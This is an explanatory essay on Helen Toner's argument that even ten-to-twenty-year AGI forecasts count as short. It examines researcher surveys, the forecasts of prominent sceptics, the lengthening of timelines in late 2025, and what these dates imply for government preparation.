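# Helen Toner's argument that even "long" AGI timelines are now short

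## What "short" and "long" timelines meant before ChatGPT

Helen Toner (2025) argued in the newsletter *Rising Tide* that a forecast of human-level artificial intelligence in ten or twenty years, which people in the field now call "long", would once have counted as very short. She argued that even ten or twenty years is so little time that governments and AI companies should already be preparing. Toner is an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former board member of OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022.

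Part of this argument is a claim about history, and surveys of AI researchers make it possible to check.

### Dates, medians and thresholds

A timeline is a forecast of how long it will be until AI reaches some threshold. Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over many years instead of naming a single year. The median forecast is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached the threshold.

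A median alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is, and these distributions usually have a long tail of late dates. In *Broad Timelines*, published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of a similar distribution. Those who worry about catastrophe stress that such AI could arrive in a few years, while more conservative people stress that ten or twenty years is more likely, and one person can consistently believe both.

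The date also depends on which kind of AI is being forecast. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, but forecasters differ on how capable a system must be to count. Toner prefers "human-level AI" because the phrase is openly vague and leads people to ask "human-level at what?" Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He pointed out in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that a system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might do this while lacking many human abilities. A forecaster can therefore expect transformative AI well before AGI.

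Small changes in the threshold for advanced AI can greatly change the forecast date. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks humans are paid to do. The median answer was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%.

### The old debate

According to Toner, proponents of short timelines used to say that extremely advanced AI had a real chance of arriving within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing at once because preparation could take years or decades. Researchers would have to work out how to make such systems safe, countries would have to agree on which ones were too dangerous to build, and companies would need security good enough to stop adversaries from stealing them. Opponents answered that nothing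 suggested AI would get very advanced in, say, the next 30 years. They wanted attention on the harms of existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions, and some dismissed AGI as science fiction.

Toner thinks the disagreement made sense, because the two camps drew opposite conclusions about what to do from different views about dates. She does not say who was right. The short camp claimed only that AGI had a chance of arriving early, which is compatible with a median many decades off, while the long camp mostly denied that there was evidence for early arrival. A present-day sceptic whose best guess is 20 years is therefore making a stronger claim than most of the old short camp needed to make, and Toner's comparison understates the change in this respect.

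Karnofsky's 2016 post, Toner's example, shows how modest the claim could be. Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and Karnofsky wrote 8,500 words, by Toner's count, to justify a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. He called the 10% "moderately robust" and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the figure at 1% or more.

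Karnofsky relied mainly on long discussions with three junior researchers, Dario Amodei (now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and gave little weight to expert surveys and trends in computing power. The three had been listing the core open problems in AI. The list did not look especially long, many of its items might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, had also helped cut the best error rate in a standard image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, and it seemed to work for many other tasks. Karnofsky admitted that the three were friends and not a representative sample.

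Much of the post answers people who would think even 10% too high. Some pointed to the field's past false alarms, others to how extreme the predicted event was. Karnofsky also distinguished the argument from "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of enormous stakes determines a decision. Karnofsky quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng for the opposing view. Ng compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, and thought such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky still had to answer skeptics five years later, and in 2021 devoted a whole essay in *Forecasting transformative AI* to the reaction that transformative AI in this century was "too wild" an idea. By then Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

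These posts are good evidence about the audience Karnofsky expected to meet. They are weaker evidence about what AI researchers believed.

### What AI researchers expected

The best record of that is a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The team contacted 1,634 of them in May and June 2016, just as Karnofsky's post appeared, and 352 replied. The main question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that machines without human help could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three pairs of answers, each consisting of a year and the probability that such machines would exist by then. The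 team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported the third round, which took place in autumn 2023 and widened the pool from two publication venues to six. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 answered the main question.

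| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Before ChatGPT, then, the aggregate forecast put human-level AI about 45 years away in 2016 and 37 or 38 years away in 2022, both beyond the 30-year line in Toner's account. Other surveys from the period gave similar results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019, using a slightly different definition, and got 2060. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used an easier bar in its 2012 and 2013 survey, a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical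 human", but the median among the highly cited AI scientists in its sample was still 2050. As Toner says, anyone who expected human-level AI within 20 years expected it much sooner than the profession did.

The aggregate forecast moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then became thirteen years earlier in 2023. The new date was 24 years away, within the period in which the old long-timelines camp had not expected AGI.

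The row for a 10% chance fits Toner's history less well. In 2016 the averaged curve already reached 10% by 2025, eleven years before Karnofsky's date and for a more demanding kind of AI. So Karnofsky's claim cannot have been bold for exceeding the probabilities researchers gave when asked. Averaging explains some of this, because the average would still be 10% if a tenth of respondents were certain that such AI would arrive within nine years and the rest were certain that it would not. Karnofsky, looking at earlier surveys, also thought that most respondents were answering without much thought. Treating such a probability as a reason to spend money and change plans was unusual in 2016.

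The exact years are also less reliable than the change over time, measured with the same wording. Full automation of labour, the last row of the table, means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That sounds like nearly the same event as high-level machine intelligence, yet researchers put it about 70 years later, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They also found a gap between two ways of asking the main question. Respondents who had to name a year for a given probability reached 50% in 17 years, while those who had to give a probability for a given year reached it in 34. Even 34 years was shorter than the combined figure from 2022, so the fall in 2023 does not depend on the choice of format.

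Because response rates were low, enthusiasts may be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several precautions, including payments and an invitation that kept the topic vague. It says AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but estimates that they make up at most about a tenth of respondents. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did and replied less often, which would, if anything, make the survey's dates too late.

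AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel of AI experts when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 2047. Those years assume that the panel reaches agreement before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The question differs too much from Grace's to extend the series, but the results show that a forecast of more than 20 years was still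 ordinary among experts in 2026, regardless of what people closest to the AI companies had come to call long.

### Twenty years away since 1965

Forecasts of about twenty years are also nothing new. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. If people have always said "twenty years", today's twenty-year forecasts may reflect habit more than evidence about machines.

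Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested that suspicion on a database of predictions going back to 1950. They reduced 95 of them to a single date each for human-level AI. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21, or about a third, gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The suggested reason is that a date about twenty years off makes the predictor's work seem relevant now but can't be proved false during the predictor's current career. Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and their spread looked much like that of the rest.

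Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the error to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, which they had read as recording whether the predictor was an expert. Both accepted the correction. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who made them. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists and 27% among other AI researchers. Another 23% of the other AI researchers' predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The samples were small, and Armstrong still saw some clustering at 10 to 25 years in all three groups, but it was much stronger among AGI researchers and futurists.

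That division supports the best reply on Toner's behalf. Her claim concerns what sceptics and the mainstream would accept, so a long line of hopeful predictions from people who had devoted themselves to AGI does not contradict it. The historical record mostly supports this reply. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed past forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, placed the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973. In a survey of British and American computer scientists from the end of that period, almost all already expected human-level computing to take more than twenty years. Afterwards, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect. About 70% of the individual forecasts he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or one interviewer's subjects in 2011 and 2012. Survey respondents need to be divided in the same way. Walsh (2017), in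 *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, observed that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI.

Muehlhauser did keep a version of the worry, which was that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may settle on something between 10 and 50 years. The median published forecast had indeed moved later by about one year for every year that passed. But this habit does not explain the results of Grace's surveys. In 2016, researchers gave a forecast of 45 years, or 2061. Had they simply repeated that number, they would have answered 2067 in 2022 and 2068 in 2023. They actually answered 2060 and 2047.

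It is harder to say how far the change reached beyond AI. When a reader reposted the opening of Toner's essay on an online forum, one commenter objected that long timelines had shortened only among people in tech circles. The commenter reported that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether an AI could soon do their job. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". Grace's surveys can't be used to settle the question because all their respondents publish AI research.

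## The April 2025 essay and its evidence

Toner's *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) was the first post of *Rising Tide*. In the subtitle, Toner wrote that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring". The argument runs in five steps:

1. The old disagreement was reasonable, because each side's advice followed from its dates.
2. Leaders of AI companies now forecast human-level AI, or something beyond it, within a few years.
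3. Prominent sceptics now forecast it in a decade or two.
4. Both sides' dates therefore fall within the period that people used to call "short".
5. The old reason for dismissing preparation has therefore gone, and the work should start now.

Toner had made a similar case six months earlier without citing the sceptics. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, she said that people in public and policy debates often treat AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers trying to build it are entirely serious. Many of them thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She argued that even if the shortest estimates were wrong, human-level AI in the next decade or two was a real possibility that required significant preparation immediately.

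A senator could have discounted that evidence because, as Toner also told the subcommittee, AI companies are under enormous pressure to raise money from investors, and seeming close to AGI makes this easier. People known for doubting the companies have no such motive, so the 2025 version relies heavily on their forecasts.

### What the forecasts are about

Toner mostly avoids "AGI" in the essay because she thinks the term confuses more than it clarifies. She welcomes questions about what "human-level" means, as long as people don't use them to deny the overall trend towards more capable systems. She did use the term "AGI" before the Senate, to mean AI "roughly as smart as a human", but said that policymakers did not need a perfect definition. She thought it mattered more that companies were spending billions of dollars on machines to do tasks that only people could once do, and seemed to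 be making progress.

Ord's Forethought essay defends such vague terms by comparing AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say at which step they enter the cloud, but thinking of it as a cloud still helps them plan the climb. This helps less once they are inside it, and Ord thought it was already debatable in 2026 whether AI had reached that point.

The loose wording weakens Toner's argument, because the two sides' dates are for different things. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he described the same prospect as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and said it would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Both statements describe AI well above the level of a typical person, so Amodei and the sceptics disagree by more than the difference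 between their dates.

Some people outside the companies also give early dates. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading academic AI researchers, have predicted human-level AI in 5 to 20 years. Ord also reproduces a graph from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, showing that the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so the graph mainly records a change among people who were already interested in AGI.

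### Three sceptics

Ord summarises Toner as claiming that "many staunch proponents of long timelines" now expect human-level AI in just 10 or 20 years. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Ege Erdil are three of the best-known people with late forecasts, and the claim fits each differently.

LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more".

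"At least ten years" is a lower bound, the earliest date the speaker takes seriously. Someone with a median estimate of 2036 could truthfully say it, and so could someone with a median of 2090. Listing LeCun as forecasting AGI in a decade therefore mistakes his minimum for his best guess. He added "probably much more," so he evidently thought a date well after 2034 more likely than not, though he did not say how much later.

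LeCun's timeline sounded shorter on another occasion. He explained that by "very far" he did not mean centuries and perhaps not even decades, "but it's several years". These two remarks are hard to reduce to a single median estimate. The safest reading is that he doubted human-level AI would come before the mid-2030s but did not rule it out soon afterwards.

Even that differs noticeably from the old long-timelines position, so the claim about sceptics could mean either that they now expect human-level AI within twenty years or only that they no longer rule it out. LeCun's words support the weaker version. Toner's title requires the stronger version, but the weaker one is enough for her conclusion about preparation, because a possibility can be worth preparing for well before it becomes the most likely outcome.

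Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, fits the stronger version well. In September 2025 he put AGI between 2033 and 2040, 8 to 15 years away. He made this forecast five months after Toner's essay appeared, so she could not have used it, but it is what one would expect from her argument.

It also shows how much the meaning of scepticism had changed. That autumn, in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus argued that large language models are "not the royal road" to AGI. He cited Apple research as confirming that even "reasoning" models fail when problems differ from their training data, and wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 "came late and fell short". Yet by his own dates, "not imminent" meant about eight years away at the earliest.

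Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a true median, so his forecast is the easiest of the three to compare with others. In 2025, his median for the full automation of remote work, meaning any job a person can do entirely through a computer, was about 20 years away, or 2045. He called this aggressive by most people's standards. That date is at the edge of Toner's range, and half of his probability falls after it.

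Erdil's reasons concern how fast AI can spread through the economy. Many people who expect automation in much less than ten years rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, which then speeds up further improvements. Erdil doubted that such a loop could suddenly make AI's real-world impact grow ten times faster, because researchers would still need computing power for experiments and data from the real world, which better software can't supply. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. He expected AI systems to become slower and more expensive as people gave them longer tasks that involve acting on their own and handling images or sound.

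The current views of these three don't show whether they have changed their minds, and only Erdil's can be compared with an earlier forecast. In 2023 he, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord reports that Erdil's distribution has since moved earlier, while Kokotajlo's has moved later. Showing a change for LeCun or Marcus would require an older forecast from each for a similar threshold. The old dismissal was usually "no sign of it yet", which gives no date from which to measure a change.

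Toner's comparison also works only for central estimates. Ord points to Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts, in which the years for 10% and 90% cumulative probability were always at least half a century apart. Most forecasters on either side would give some probability to dates that even the old long-timelines camp would have considered far off.

### Objections from readers

The reader who described the laughing physicists offered two explanations. Physicists may not know the latest AI systems, or people in tech may not know the latest physics and so underestimate how much an AI would have to do.

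Toner can accept most of this. She began her Senate testimony with the same gap, calling it the biggest disconnect between public perceptions and the views of AI insiders, and treated it as a reason for policymakers to pay attention. But the gap doesn't show who is right. People who build AI know more about the systems, but they are also a self-selected group with money and careers invested in success. The physicists know their own work, but they were answering the narrower question of whether AI could soon do their job.

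The objection would be stronger if it cited AI researchers. The median dates in Grace's 2023 survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel were both more than twenty years away, so "a decade or two" describes the views of well-known sceptics better than those of the typical researcher. The surveys do less to weaken the case for preparing, because Grace's respondents also thought a much earlier date was possible.

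Another reader argued that the burden of proof still lies with people who expect fast progress. This reader cited a survey of AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, and the reader took this to imply longer timelines.

The result counts against the quickest route, in which companies reach AGI just by building larger versions of what they have. But the question was about a method, so the result doesn't show when researchers expect AGI. A researcher who doubts that scaling will be enough may expect the missing idea within a year or only after a century. Marcus shares the majority's doubt and still puts AGI between 2033 and 2040. Toner doesn't assume that scaling will be enough either, and in June 2025 she listed how far the current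 paradigm can go among the unresolved debates about AI.

The same reader pointed out that expert forecasters had remained sceptical of short timelines even after hearing the arguments for them. Their scepticism is a reason to doubt Amodei's dates, but it has less bearing on a forecast of fifteen years.

In October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short timelines, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%, and compared it to the chance of the Green Party's Jill Stein winning the next US presidential election. Bouchard defined AGI as a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, and is at least as good as they are at working reliably, coping with novelty and learning from few examples. One commenter replied that this bar was too high because AI could automate all human labour while learning less efficiently than people. Bouchard answered that this did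 not seem true even of self-driving cars, and that a system that could not deal with novelty could not do the work of a scientist or a journalist.

Bouchard flatly contradicts Amodei. The conflict with Toner is less clear, because her "decade or two" runs from 2035 to 2045 and Bouchard's figure covers only earlier years. Bouchard claimed not to know about the later years, and said AGI might take significantly more or less than 100 years.

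The implications of Bouchard's low figure for 2032 depend on the reason for it. If Bouchard thinks every year carries the same minute chance, the total by 2045 would still be under 0.3%, which few people would consider enough to justify reorganising a government. If Bouchard instead thinks AGI requires discoveries that will take at least seven years, the chance could rise steeply after that. The second reading better fits Bouchard's stress on how poorly anyone understands intelligence or how to measure it. It would mean that Bouchard rejects forecasts of AGI within a few years but does not rule out Toner's range. Bouchard is still a counterexample to any suggestion that all sceptics have settled on a date within twenty years.

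### The preparations

According to an AI-generated abstract of her essay, Toner wants researchers to advance the sciences of measurement, interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs) and alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend). The abstract says she also wants independent organisations that can verify developers' claims, international consensus on safety, and more technical expertise inside governments.

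Much of this was in Toner's Senate testimony. She said scientists had no agreed way to tell how quickly AI was approaching AGI, compare the abilities of different models, or assess their risks. Companies handled problems as they arose, using methods she called "bandaids" that were unlikely to hold as systems got smarter. She asked Congress to fund research on measurement and safety through agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, require audits of some AI systems, and create a federal authority to license the auditors. Companies could then share confidential information with vetted outsiders, and lawmakers would not have to rely on the companies' own accounts of their work.

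Other requests were specific to American law. Developers of high-stakes systems would have to disclose their training data, safety tests and serious incidents. Employees who reported dangers would get stronger legal protection, and Congress would clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. Toner also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that the government could introduce quickly or slowly as AI advanced.

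A date twenty years away calls for action now only if preparation takes a long time, as the old short-timelines camp thought. Ord gives the example of AI governance, a field Allan Dafoe was trying to found about ten years before Ord's essay. Ord did not know what the phrase meant then, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. If a profession of AI auditors grew at a similar pace from 2025, it would be ready around 2035, two years into Marcus's range.

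Toner told the senators that her proposals would also help with many problems AI was already causing. That should appeal to the old long-timelines camp, which wanted attention on present harms. It also means the case for audits or whistleblower protection depends less on when AGI arrives. Timelines matter more for work that is mainly useful if very advanced systems are coming, such as research on how to control them.

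Some opposition did not depend on when human-level AI would arrive. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" and objected to people who want to keep AI systems locked away for security reasons. Someone who agrees with him could expect human-level AI by 2040 and still oppose an international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to release. AI companies argued instead that regulation was premature because the science of AI safety was so young. Toner replied that the same companies had nevertheless found the money and talent to build ever more capable systems.

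## The lengthening of late 2025 and the case that urgency remained

Toner published her essay when confidence about AGI was high. OpenAI had recently introduced o1 and o3, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". By the end of the year many forecasters had moved their dates later, and people used Toner's argument to say that the later dates changed little.

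### Why the dates moved

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in January 2026, Wiblin (2026) traced much of the lengthening of timelines to disappointment with reasoning models. Companies had trained these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. People in the industry hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, but in 2025 the models got much better at mathematics and code without becoming able to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened their timeline, because such a carry-over had been one plausible route to very fast progress.

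The gains were also hard to repeat. Wiblin, relying largely on Toby Ord's analyses, attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement to giving models more time to think. Companies could increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to spend ten or a hundred minutes on every ordinary question. More training also required a lot of computing power. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of training models to predict the next word, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right.

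Some older doubts also gained ground. AI systems did not learn on the job as a new employee does, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models were becoming impressive at the rate short timelines predicted but useful at the rate long ones did. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, relied on a model that left out how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have made the easy ones. When the team corrected this, its dates moved back by one to two years.

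Wiblin was not confident in the technical explanation, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns before and found something else to scale up each time. His caution was justified, since Metaculus forecasters had brought their date forward to April 2030 by November 2026.

### How far they moved

At the start of 2025, the Metaculus forecast for AGI was July 2031, about 6.5 years away. By the time of Wiblin's episode, it was November 2033, about 7.8 years away. The date had moved back by two years and four months, but a year had passed, so the wait had grown by only about 1.3 years, or 20%. That increase reversed roughly 3% of the earlier fall from about 50 years to about 5.

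The size of the change depends a little on the starting point. In late 2024, the Metaculus median for Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was January 2032, which would make the later move even smaller. From either starting point, the move is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. The middle half of the probability ran from July 2027 to April 2043 in late 2024, and from October 2028 to June 2045 at the end of October 2025, so almost any year that was credible before the lengthening was still credible after it.

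People who had expected AGI soonest revised their forecasts by more. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, went from expecting it in about three years to expecting it in five or six. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 when it was published in April 2025. By November, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. So "modest" fairly describes the change on Metaculus, but not the change for someone who had planned for AGI within three years and now had twice as long.

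### Two readings of the same delay

The White House drew the opposite conclusion to Toner's. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

It was too early to prove the short forecasts wrong, because none of their dates had passed. Amodei had named 2026 or 2027, and even *AI 2027* came from writers whose median forecasts were 2028 or later when it was published. GPT-5 was evidence for somewhat later dates, and forecasters had treated it that way. But progress had continued. Wiblin cited an index from Epoch AI in which the best available model improved twice as fast after April 2024 as before, though some of that probably came from extra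 thinking time. On one difficult reasoning test, OpenAI had cut the cost of matching an earlier score from $4,500 a question to $11 within about a year.

Sacks and Krishnan had a stronger case if they were objecting to the use of very early dates to justify policy. Toner shared part of that worry. In interviews that *MIT Technology Review* published in December 2025, she warned that aggressive dates could produce a "boy-who-cried-wolf" moment, in which people stop listening because the predicted year has passed uneventfully. Marcus used the same image in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* and argued that the damage had already begun. He thought talk of imminent AGI had made governments want unreliable systems, even for use in war, and had drawn attention away from present problems such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography.

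The journalist Garrison Lovely conducted those interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most told him that their timelines had lengthened slightly, he reports in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." But the group still did not think the work could wait. Toner repeated to Lovely that forecasts had shortened dramatically. She added that if AGI were possible at any time in even the next 30 years, that would be "a huge fucking deal" and many people should be working on it.

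The remark about 30 years changes her argument. In the April essay she had treated a lack of concern as reasonable for people who saw no sign of AGI within 30 years. If the possibility of AGI within 30 years is enough to justify preparing, governments should also have been preparing in 2016, when Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years. The case for preparing would then depend on what preparation can achieve and what happens without it, rather than on whether forecasts have shortened.

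Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took a similar position, telling Lovely that the case for safety work "isn't about imminence". He compared the situation to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067, which nobody would propose to ignore until 2066. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, also supported starting early. Russell's comparison shows why a distant date can still call for work now, but in his example the asteroid is known to be coming. With AI, people disagree about whether there will be an impact as well as when.

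Wiblin ended his episode with Toner's essay. He said two years would be nowhere near enough to prepare the world for machines that could do all human intellectual work, and "ten years isn't comfortable either". In retelling the essay, he said that both Marcus and LeCun now thought such AI was "probably about 10 years away". That fits Marcus's range, but LeCun thought ten years was the minimum.

Wiblin also argued that if AGI does not arrive by about 2032, it could take considerably longer. AI has grown partly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. If that growth continues, AI will by then be using such a large share that little will be left to take, and a single new model might cost a trillion dollars to train. Progress would then depend mainly on how fast manufacturers could build more chip factories and improve the chips. A forecaster can therefore put a lot of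 probability on the next few years and a lot on much later ones, rather than moving the whole forecast back by the same amount.

### From a date to a decision

A simple calculation shows how much the 2025 change should matter to someone planning preparations. The numbers here are illustrative and are nobody's forecast. Suppose the time until AGI follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is

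Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / 0.8),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.8 sets the spread. With that spread, about two-thirds of the probability lies between the median divided by 2.2 and the median multiplied by 2.2. The table gives the chance that AGI arrives before a preparation that starts today is complete.

| Median wait for AGI | Three-year preparation | Ten-year preparation |
|---|---|---|
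| 6.5 years | 17% | 70% |
| 7.8 years | 12% | 62% |
| 15 years | 2% | 31% |

The Metaculus change from 6.5 to 7.8 years makes little difference to a ten-year project. Even with a median of 15 years, the project has a 31% chance of finishing too late. If the spread is widened to 1.4, roughly what the Metaculus quartiles imply, that chance rises to 39%.

The lengthening of timelines in 2025 matters more for short projects, especially for people who began with early dates. If Ladish's estimates of three years and later five and a half years are treated as medians, the chance that AGI arrives before a three-year project is complete falls from 50% to 22%, a large change for that kind of planning.

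The case for starting now depends on how likely a delay is to turn success into failure, not on how likely the project is to finish late. At a median of 6.5 years, the ten-year project will probably finish too late even if it starts today, and a planner might do better to choose something quicker. If a government puts off the project by five years, the delay makes it too late only if AGI arrives between the tenth year and the fifteenth. The chance of that is 15% with a median of 6.5 years, 17% with 7.8 and 19% with 15. With a median of 50 years, close to the old Metaculus average, it is only 4%.

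On these assumptions, the lengthening of timelines in late 2025 slightly strengthened the case for starting slow work at once, because that work became more likely to finish in time. The earlier fall in timelines from 50 years mattered far more. This supports Toner's claim that the earlier fall should influence policy more than the recent lengthening, but only for preparations that take about ten years and are useful mainly when complete.

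The calculation also leaves out whether early work is useful and how much is at stake. Ten years spent on a method of controlling AI would achieve little if the eventual systems worked quite differently. A 19% chance that delay is decisive justifies great expense if the alternative is catastrophe, but perhaps not if institutions could repair the damage afterwards. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for building government capacity early, makes several of its assumptions explicit. A sceptic could accept its "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years but reject its other assumptions, that the capabilities and risks of such systems are deeply uncertain and that the systems will inevitably need some government oversight.

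### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people could keep control of it without "drastic policy interventions". They distinguished inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process of organisations learning to use them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

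If this is right, preparations would not have to be finished by the time a laboratory builds AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They would also object to calculations like the one above. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from many similar accidents, but nobody has comparable past cases or a precise model for AI catastrophe. They thought governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such guesses.

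They still want governments to act. They favour resilience, which they define as "taking actions now" so that society can cope better with unexpected developments. Many of these actions are "no regret" measures, useful whatever happens with AI, and they overlap heavily with Toner's list, including transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They expect such restrictions to fail as training gets cheaper, and meanwhile to concentrate power in a few companies.

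The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answered in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its best point about timing is that the most eager users determine the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic system, but AI companies can use a new model for their own research at once, and the group expects the greatest acceleration to start there. Kapoor and Narayanan later acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, that attackers do not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow diffusion therefore gives governments more time to deal with lost jobs than with cyberattacks.

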